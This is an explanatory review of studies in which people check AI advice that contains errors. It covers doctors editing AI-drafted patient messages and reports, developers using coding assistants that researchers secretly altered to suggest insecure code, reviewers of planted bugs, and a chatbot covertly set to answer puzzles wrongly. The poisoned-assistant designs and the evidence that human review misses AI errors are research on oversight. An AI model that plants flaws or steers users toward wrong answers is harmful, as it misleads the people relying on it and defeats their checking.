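The registered aim was to improve scores on vignettes with flawed recommendations, but the abstract reports only the average score across all six vignettes. If the cues affected only the flawed vignettes, they raised scores on those by about 15 points. That would be roughly half of the 28-point gap in the first trial, if the two trials were comparable.

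The cues might also have made physicians doubt sound recommendations. Under the registered rule, a correct diagnosis with an average confidence of 99% would get an orange light, which signals a need for continued vigilance. On the other hand, a green light or a high rating could have encouraged physicians to accept good advice that they would otherwise have rejected. All of the following combinations would produce the reported average:

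| Effect of cues when advice is right | Effect when advice is wrong | Average with half the advice wrong | Average with 10% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | +11.2 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| −4.0 | +19.2 | +7.6 | −1.7 |

The last column shows why this matters. In a trial where half of the advice is wrong, a cue that makes people suspicious has many chances to help and few to do harm. If the same model is right 90% of the time in a hospital, the cue's effect on how doctors use correct advice counts nine times as much as its effect on how they use wrong advice. A loss of 4 points on the correct recommendations would then make the cues harmful on average. Doctors might still accept the cues if the errors they prevented were more dangerous than the ones they caused.

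Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data, without names, when a journal publishes the paper. Anyone could then calculate the two effects separately and compare how physicians responded to sound recommendations under different lights.

The traffic light might also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. When researchers alter a sound recommendation, the models that rate it may detect the mistake easily because they would have given a different answer themselves. With a natural error, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistake, and the other two models might make the same one, since they were trained on much of the same material. The light could then stay orange or even turn green when physicians most need a warning. Testing the cues on ChatGPT-5.1's own diagnostic errors would show how much they help with natural errors.

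## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages and reports that contain errors

A doctor checking an AI-drafted reply to a patient may have to find one wrong statement among a dozen, all written in the same fluent prose. The doctor has to notice the error, realise that it matters and rewrite it. If the doctor changes nothing, the error reaches the patient. This task differs from consulting ChatGPT about a diagnosis, where physicians know which question it has answered and can compare its answer with their own.

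Doctors are increasingly moving from drafting messages to reviewing AI drafts, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads every draft before it goes out. *From authoring to editing* points out that this works only if clinicians are good at reviewing and actually do it, and argues that the published evidence on AI note-taking addresses neither condition.

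Experimenters can test doctors' review as a safeguard by counting how many known errors remain in the final text. A doctor who deleted every draft and started again would score perfectly on this count, so a complete assessment would also measure the time doctors spend and any sound passages they make worse.

### Twenty physicians and 18 messages

Biro and colleagues ran such a test with patient messages and published it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

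- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. This is a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, caused by a lack of insulin, and it can begin with vomiting and stomach pain.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each handled four AI drafts that contained errors. On average they missed 66.6% of the errors, or about 53 of 80. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors.

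For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of physicians (seven to nine people) made no edits. Another four to eight must have changed the wording but left the error in. Overall, a little under half of the physicians who edited a flawed draft still sent the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful checking would therefore overestimate how much checking its doctors did.

Neither account makes clear whether the researchers wrote the errors themselves or picked them from a model's output. They seem to have added at least the typo themselves, because language models seldom misspell drug names.

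Two of the errors were wrong statements, and the other two were missing warnings. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, suggests that omissions are harder to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Biro and colleagues' results give this little support. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and the average was about 13, then about 13 missed each of the others, including the typo. Some may have seen the typo and thought it too trivial to fix, but readers of the final text can't tell. The sample is also small. When 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

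Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts among the 18 may have made the physicians less careful, since people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. The flight-simulator experiments make this plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it tested only one proportion of flawed drafts. A second group with two flawed drafts, or eight, would show whether physicians check more carefully when errors are common. Biro and colleagues also suggest burnout and a tendency to accept a plausible answer without considering alternatives, which fit their results equally well.

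### The physicians' own ratings

After the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% believed they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent at least one error.

The safety ratings are more reasonable than they seem. Most of the drafts contained no significant error, and a physician might call drafts "safe to use" on the understanding that a doctor checks them first. But these physicians were the ones checking, and most evidently did not know how much they had missed. Asking them to estimate how many errors they had let through would have measured their awareness of missed errors more directly than asking about safety in general.

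The comparison is possible only because the researchers knew where the errors were. In everyday use, a physician who misses an error has no reason to lower their opinion of the tool, and an outside auditor has to decide what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited notes from three AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Two AI models verified the suspected errors, and changing only their instructions raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. With a range that wide, nobody could establish whether physicians who called the notes safe were mistaken.

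Even when researchers plant an error deliberately, people can disagree about how serious it is, although few doctors would call missing a child's ketoacidosis insignificant. For *RadMatch* (2026), a test of methods for scoring radiology reports, researchers injected errors that they intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists later marked many invented findings as errors but graded 71% of these insignificant, often because the added finding was harmless.

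Studies with known errors also help to interpret clinicians' reports of their own checking. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less completely. The survey could not tell whether they were complacent or were sensibly concentrating on risky passages. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did not catch the ketoacidosis error more often than the typo, as they should have if they had been concentrating on the riskiest messages.

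### What physicians would have written themselves

A miss rate of two-thirds does not show how much harm the drafts did, because some physicians writing without a draft would also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug or given outdated vaccination advice.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, none of them planted by researchers. Six physicians had also written notes on the same patients by hand. For the six cases with omissions, 21 of the 36 handwritten notes (58%) left out the same item, so the drafts could have raised the omission rate by at most 42 percentage points, even if no physician had repaired any of them. The fabrication is easier to attribute to the AI, because the draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, which a doctor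 writing from memory would be unlikely to do. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Borrowing an unaided error rate from another study would be risky, because comparisons of human and AI writing disagree even about which is better:

- *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* found an average of 1.82 errors in physicians' summaries and 2.91 in the AI's, with no significant difference in potential for harm.
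- HealthDay (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes produced lower-quality notes than 18 human note takers on five standard cases.
- At a South African hospital, clinically significant errors were at least five times as frequent in handwritten notes as in AI notes that no clinician had reviewed, according to *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*.

Biro and colleagues' detection rates also leave out any benefit from the other 14 drafts. If physicians writing alone would have made equally serious mistakes in 20% of their replies to the four messages with flawed drafts, those drafts raised the rate by about 47 percentage points. If sound drafts prevented serious mistakes in 2% of the other replies, 96% of drafts would have to be sound to avoid net harm. If they prevented serious mistakes in 10% of those replies, 82% would be enough. Only 78% of the drafts in the experiment were sound, but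 real drafts may be better. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a study in which about 7% of GPT-4's replies to hypothetical cancer patients risked severe harm or death. If the other 93% are counted as sound, that share falls between the two thresholds, so whether such drafts help or hurt depends on the missing figures for how often physicians make serious mistakes on their own and how often sound drafts prevent them.

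Doctors can also ignore a draft. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians in three live systems used between 12% and 36% of the drafts they were offered, and in one of those systems they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. These studies date from 2024, and use may have grown since. Biro and colleagues told physicians to work from the drafts, so their results describe what happens once a doctor has decided to use one. If doctors tend to discard the bad drafts and keep the good ones, errors in drafts would do less harm in practice than in the experiment.

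### Radiology drafts compared with a template

An earlier study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), compared reporting with and without AI drafts. One radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, each starting from an AI draft for half of the scans and from a standard template for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports, and for half of the scans the researchers had it insert one to three errors, such as false or missed findings. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

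| | AI draft | Standard template |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 29 |
| Median time | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The time saving was statistically significant, although one reader saved very little. The difference in errors was not statistically significant. The averages correspond to about eight errors with the drafts and 11 with the template. On a rough calculation, counts this small are compatible with anything from 70% fewer errors per report with the drafts to 75% more. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may speed up reporting "without compromising diagnostic accuracy", but 59 reports are too few to establish that. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

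Their outcome counts the reader's own mistakes as well as surviving planted errors, so it measures the overall effect of the drafts and gives no detection rate, though it does set a limit on one. The readers handled about 15 flawed drafts, which contained at least 15 errors in total, and only about eight significant errors remained in all 30 reports. So at least seven or so of the planted errors, nearly half, must have disappeared or seemed unimportant to the independent radiologist. These readers may have checked more carefully than Biro and colleagues' physicians, perhaps because they had the scan in front of them. But some planted errors could have survived without being counted, since many false findings are harmless, as the radiologists in *RadMatch* showed.

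This comparison is unusual because the template describes a normal chest, and radiologists change whatever does not apply. For a patient with a lung mass, the template is wrong until the reader corrects it. An AI draft that omits the mass contains the same normal description, so any extra harm must come from the reader's belief that the AI has already looked. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. This drew attention to invented findings but not to omissions, which may have made the invented ones easier to catch. Separate results for each kind of error would test this, but a study with three readers is too small to provide them. Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference from the template, either for drafts with errors or for those without, and caution that these subgroups were small.

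### Errors in hospital summaries

Few experiments seem to plant errors in AI-written clinical notes and ask clinicians to correct them. The closest evidence comes from errors that the AI made on its own. Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York had physicians edit two summaries for each of 100 hospital admissions, one written by a physician and one by a language model. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that trainee doctors changed less of the AI's text than of the physicians' text, yet senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The study itself, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, adds that these inaccuracies were typically not severe. Editors had only ten minutes to review the patient's record and three minutes to make changes, which may have led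 them to miss more errors.

The lead author, William Small, warns that AI can lead clinicians to believe its text is correct. The result would also arise if the AI's summaries started with more inaccuracies and editors caught the same share of them in both versions. Planting the same error in both summaries would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers tried to conceal which text was which. If they succeeded, the difference cannot be due to a belief that a machine wrote the text, and polished writing becomes the more likely cause.

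Human review can work very well on other kinds of draft. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is probably easier to catch than a plausible false statement.

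## Programmers offered insecure or faulty code

Programmers usually check code by running it, but code that lets an attacker in often runs exactly as intended. Insecure code can therefore be even harder for a programmer to notice than a fluent false sentence is for a doctor.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional developers would notice insecure code in an AI assistant's suggestions. The 30 participants worked for three software companies and had an average of ten years' programming experience. They wrote code to encrypt users' social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database, and find the internet address for a domain name. Ten developers had a completion tool, which suggests how to continue the code they are typing. Ten had a generation tool, which writes code from a description in English. The other ten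 had no AI tool and could search the web.

The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks, without telling the participants. The suggestions contained four flaws. The encryption code used a fixed key where a random one was needed, and a weak mode (method of applying the cipher). The database query and the address lookup would both have let an attacker insert their own commands.

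| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Altered completion tool | Altered generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Address lookup open to attack | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

The figures in brackets are the shares of developers who kept the tool's insecure suggestion. The remaining flaws were the developers' own.

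Across the four flaws, developers with the generation tool left 34 of 40 possible instances in their code, and those without AI left 16 of 38 (one of them failed the encryption task). Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the groups, but their test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 118 outcomes as independent. The outcomes came from 30 people, so the test overstates the certainty. The biggest difference is still significant in a more cautious test. Eight of ten developers with the generation tool used the weak encryption mode, against one of nine without AI, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

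The completion tool did less damage partly because developers saw fewer of its suggestions. Most of that group began by searching the web, and pasting in complete code did not activate the tool. Their lower acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that they were more alert. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion to switch to the weak mode while fixing an unrelated error.

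### Noticed, repaired or kept

Because the researchers knew where each flaw was, they could check how each developer handled it, which a count of secure programs would not have shown. One developer with the generation tool replaced the weak encryption mode but kept the fixed key. Another tried to generate a random key but ran into errors, ran short of time, and went back to the fixed one, though he repaired the flaws in the other two tasks. A third rejected the tool's code for two tasks, mainly because he doubted it would work rather than because of security.

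Interviews after the tasks helped to explain why so many flaws remained. Most developers with the generation tool skimmed the suggested code, checked that it produced the expected output and submitted it. Security specialists did no better than other developers. None of the eight specialists who had an AI tool used a secure key, compared with two of the 12 other developers. Most of the specialists knew about the security problems in general but were unfamiliar with secure encryption practice, and said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

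Nine of the ten developers with the generation tool kept its insecure database query, but nine of the ten without AI also wrote an insecure query, so the harm when wrong was zero for that flaw. The harm was 56 percentage points for the fixed key, 69 for the weak mode and 50 for the address lookup.

The developers without AI also owed some of their success to luck. Eight wrote a secure address lookup because the function they used is secure by default, and they had not considered the setting that would have made it insecure. Four found the same web page with a secure example of encryption. The comparison is therefore between altered AI tools and what a web search happened to return in 2023.

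No group used an unaltered AI tool, so the study can't show whether developers would have been better off with an ordinary assistant than without one. Ordinary tools also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote programs for high-risk scenarios, and about 40% of them were vulnerable.

### An ordinary assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared 33 people given an unaltered assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model with 14 who worked without AI, a comparison that Oh and colleagues left out. Most participants were students, and everyone could search the web. They had up to two hours for the tasks, and the researchers analysed five of them.

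| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a database entry | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. According to the abstract, people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but the evidence is weaker than this implies. When the researchers combined all the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). None of the five tasks showed a significant effect on its own after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not apply this correction to the simpler comparisons that reached significance.

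This design measures only the assistant's net effect on security. Someone with a secure answer may have received sound code, repaired bad code or ignored the assistant. Perry and colleagues partly distinguished these cases by watching screen recordings and noting whether each mistake came from the AI, the web or the participant. They found that participants had heavily edited the AI's output in 87% of secure answers, which suggests that repair was common. Participants wrote their own requests, so they did not all face the same insecure suggestion, but the researchers could see how people fared with the mistakes that a real assistant made, at the rate it made them.

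On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

What participants are told about security may affect their code as much as the AI tool does. Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were "security-related", whereas Oh and colleagues concealed their interest in security. On the database tasks, 90% of Oh and colleagues' professionals without AI wrote vulnerable code. Among Perry and colleagues' participants without AI, mostly students, 7% did so according to the paper's text and 21% according to its results table. The two studies also used different tasks and programming languages, but earlier work without AI also suggests that instructions matter. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) had freelance developers write code to store passwords. When the instructions asked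 for security, 15 of 22 submissions were secure, compared with 5 of 21 when they didn't. A planted flaw may therefore look much more dangerous in a study that never mentions security.

### Reviewers with an artificially perfect tool

In most software teams, another programmer reviews code before it goes into use. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI affects that step. The researchers planted 48 faults in the code of 12 small programs, rather than in the AI's advice. The faults ranged from logic errors to misleading documentation and duplicated code. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who worked in three conditions: with no automated review, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a complete review that identified every planted fault. The researchers wrote the complete reviews, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants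 that these reviews were automatically generated.

| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues used the complete review to simulate a tool better than any available one, whereas a planted error makes a tool worse. This let them measure how much reviewers would gain if the tool's mistakes disappeared. Reviewers kept essentially all of the correct comments, so under-reliance was not a problem, and the median share of faults found doubled. But they saved no time, apparently because they still had to read and check each comment. Greater accuracy alone might therefore not give a company faster reviews.

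The complete reviews contained no false comments, so a reviewer who accepted every comment without thinking would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that people will use good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice from the same tool. Adding a few comments about nonexistent faults would have tested both.

ChatGPT's real reviews were closer to a natural error of omission, mentioning 42% of the planted faults on average. Reviewers who started from them found a median of 50%. If those reviewers had also found half of the faults that ChatGPT missed, as people did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They may have searched less, since they added about 4.7 issues of their own to ChatGPT's list, while people without any automated review reported 7.7. The faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

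With 24 reviews per condition, the estimates are too rough to rule out that ChatGPT's review halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a planted fault. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished, which would keep the human's search independent but take longer.

### Inserted bugs and natural ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. They compared its performance on two sets of ChatGPT answers. Paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs into the first set. The second contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier reviewer had caught.

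Raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time for natural bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

The planted bugs may have been harder to find in this comparison because of how the two sets were selected. The natural set included only mistakes that someone had already noticed, which excludes the hardest ones. Contractors had also tried to make the planted bugs difficult, checking that an AI reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

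Another experiment used difficult natural errors, taken from generated solutions to competitive programming problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from a pair in which the other was incorrect, without running the code. Reviews from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. Whether researchers find this kind of tool helpful can therefore depend on which natural errors they select.

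The inserted bugs made the measurements more consistent, since raters agreed much more often about whether a review had found a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. But CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, so without an additional search procedure, its reviews tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Training human reviewers on planted faults might have the same weakness.

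### Few experiments on coding agents

All of these results concern tools from 2024 or earlier. Coding agents now write much larger pieces of software with less supervision. In 41% of the sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Users across the dataset typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 users).

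Experiments that plant faults in an AI agent's work and record whether people catch them seem to be very rare. The closest recent study of people, *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), used a chatbot instead of an agent. It gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions, three of them with a manipulated version of ChatGPT. The study focused on what might stop developers from accepting insecure code, and examined whether security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and published guidelines changed what they did.

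Other recent studies leave the assistant unaltered. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that developers tended to put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could change this. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 participants use ordinary Copilot and checked whether they recognised security problems in their own finished code.

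An experiment on agents should probably plant other kinds of bugs as well as security flaws. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the most frequently reported bugs were functional and stability failures. Ordinary testing has the best chance of catching these.

### Tests, scanners and colleagues

A company would check code from a two-hour study further before using it, but the most basic checks would have done little to catch the flaws in Oh and colleagues' study. Compiling or running code can show that it doesn't work, but every developer's code passed the researchers' functional tests, apart from one failed encryption task. In Perry and colleagues' study, one participant wrote tests for an insecure answer from the assistant and submitted the answer after it passed.

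Software that scans code for known weaknesses should do better, since fixed keys and unsafe database queries follow familiar patterns. Oh and colleagues recommend using it along with manual security inspections. If a company uses a good scanner, their figures probably overstate how many of these flaws would reach customers.

Automated reviewers are less dependable at finding bugs that require knowledge of a particular business or field. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI model found all five textbook bugs in every run, but detection of domain-specific bugs ranged from 0% to 100%.

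Planted faults can also test a whole chain of checks. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), automated checks and a reviewing model stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific code. Without the reviewing model, most of the defects got through. The researchers also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect as controls, which most of the human studies lack. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and rejected 0 to 40 of the controls. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls, although many of their objections concerned real weaknesses.

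Code review by colleagues would catch some of the remaining flaws. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers found about half of the planted faults without AI help. If a reviewer also caught half of the flaws in Oh and colleagues' study, the share remaining would fall from 85% to about 43% with the generation tool, and from 42% to 21% without AI. The gap would narrow, but developers with the altered tool would still let through twice as many flaws. Review would lower that ratio only if reviewers caught a larger share of the tool's flaws than of the developers' own.

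Code written by AI agents does not always get even one careful review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews where review records existed, while Devin's and Codex's typically received one or two quick ones. Maintainers appear to be more careful when a change is visibly about security, since Santos (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that they took longer over such changes by agents and accepted fewer of them. But the insecure database query in Oh and colleagues' study would be part of an ordinary feature, with nothing to mark it as a security matter.

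Developers might also take more care with real work than with a laboratory exercise, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier study, students who had stored passwords insecurely often said they would have done it properly for a company. *A Password-Storage Field Study with Freelance Developers* tested this claim by hiring freelancers for a similar task. The freelancers did not store the passwords securely either, unless the researchers asked them to.

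## Reasoning problems with a chatbot set to answer wrongly

The programming studies compared AI tools, some of them altered, with no tool, but none tested right advice, wrong advice and no advice on the same tasks. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested all three on logic puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, then pooled the results, which covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

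The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people have seen this question before, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items.

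Each puzzle appeared beside a chat window running GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. It answered normally on any other subject. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed their own answers.

### Results with right, wrong and no advice

In Study 1, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone.

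| | Accuracy | Difference from no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | +25.2 |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | −14.3 |

The paper's abstract gives these differences as +25 and −15, which makes the break-even accuracy 15/40, or 37.5%. The unrounded figures give 36%. Since the researchers had set the chatbot to answer about half the puzzles correctly, having it available raised average accuracy by about 5 points.

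The break-even figure assumes that people would respond the same way to a chatbot however often it was right. If they checked a more accurate chatbot less, its errors would do more damage and the break-even figure would rise. The figure also depends on the puzzles. Participants got fewer than half of these right on their own, so they had relatively few correct answers to lose. On problems that people usually solve, the same chatbot could do more harm and less good.

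Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some of this increase was justified because they scored higher on average, but confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

### Who opened the chat

Participants in Study 1 opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. Shaw defends making the chat optional in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. He argues that researchers who display an AI's answer cannot observe whether people would have opened the chat or what they would have asked. The drawback is that people chose whether to read the chatbot's answers. Random assignment makes the 25- and 14-point differences fair estimates of the effect of having a chatbot available,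 but it does not make people who opened the chat comparable with people who didn't.

Two figures circulate for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, and they measure different things:

- 79.8% is the rate in Study 1 alone.
- 73.2% is the rate across all three studies. It includes people whom the researchers paid for right answers and told when they were wrong, and who followed wrong answers 57.9% of the time.

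Both figures count only puzzles where the chatbot was wrong and the person had opened the chat. In Study 1, people followed the chatbot on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given its wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the chat, so the chatbot's real influence can only be estimated roughly. If people who left the chat closed scored 45.8%, like the group without AI, the overall averages imply that people who opened it scored about 92% when the chatbot was right and 19% when it was wrong. These scores fit the reported behaviour well, since people who opened the chat followed 92.7% of right answers and rejected 20.2% of wrong ones.

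On this estimate, people would also have scored about 46% unaided on the puzzles where they opened the chat. Wrong advice lowered their score on those puzzles by about 27 points, so they lost roughly six in ten of the answers they would have got right. Right advice corrected nearly nine in ten of their mistakes. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

People who used the chatbot more reported more trust in AI and less need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to use it more. In Study 2, the reported test of the difference in trust has more than 2,000 degrees of freedom, although only 485 people took part. The test seems to have counted each person several times, which would overstate the certainty of the result.

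### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds to solve each puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. All participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as the unassisted comparison. Shaw and Nave classed participants as AI-Users if they opened the chat at least twice and as Independents if they didn't.

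| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unassisted puzzle | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Independents | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| AI-Users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| AI-Users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by 17.5 points among Independents but by only 8.7 points among AI-Users when the chatbot was right. Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI reduces the effect of time pressure. However, people sorted themselves into these groups after the researchers had assigned the time limit, which may have changed who opened the chat twice. In their pooled analysis, which avoids this problem by including everyone, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and with a correct chatbot. There is therefore no sign that accurate AI reduced the effect of time pressure for the average person with access to the chatbot.

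Time pressure also made people only slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the pooled analysis, the share of wrong answers that people corrected after opening the chat fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share that they rejected but replaced with another mistake rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%, so the share they followed rose by only about 4 points. The time limit seems mainly to have kept people who doubted the chatbot from finding the right answer.

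### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who opened the chat, rejection of the chatbot's wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Acceptance of its right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so participants had not simply become more suspicious of everything it said.

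Shaw and Nave interpret this as a partial remedy for excessive deference. The unassisted puzzle suggests a different explanation:

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Benefit when right (B) | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Harm when wrong (H) | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Break-even accuracy | 31% | 53% |

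Pay and feedback raised accuracy with a wrong chatbot by 14.8 points but raised unassisted accuracy by 21.8, so the harm from wrong advice grew. Without pay and feedback, wrong advice led people to miss 28% of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right, compared with 29% with pay and feedback. Right advice corrected 45% of their mistakes in one condition and 47% in the other. The doubled rejection rate may therefore have come mostly from people solving more puzzles themselves, with little change in how readily they gave up a correct answer.

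These comparisons are rough because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, so each unassisted score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The increase in harm could be chance. But the study gives no good evidence that harm fell, although the rejection rate alone suggests it did. According to the break-even figures, a chatbot that is right half the time helped people who were making little effort but was of no use to people who had a reason to think.

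Everyone who received pay also received feedback, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Pay might make people try harder, while feedback could also teach them that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### Does "cognitive surrender" mean more than over-reliance?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as accepting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission.

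They add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a system that performs better than you do. In their own experiment, for example, someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right half the time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average person working alone. Participants presumably expected GPT-4o to do much better than that. But these answers were unusually easy to check. Adding the price of the bat to the price of the ball takes a few seconds.

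*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) objects more generally that following AI advice is usually rational. A decline in independent judgment may therefore be a sensible division of labour, which makes it hard to interpret as a harm.

The experiments also did not measure how carefully people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people opened the chat, what they answered and how confident they were. In their pooled analysis, they counted anyone who followed a wrong answer after opening the chat as having surrendered, including someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing. They counted anyone who rejected a wrong answer and got the puzzle right as offloading, including someone who had already solved it and ignored the chatbot. Surrender, as measured, is over-reliance among people who opened the chat. Asking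 participants to explain their answers would be a better test, because someone who adopted an answer without thinking should struggle to defend it.

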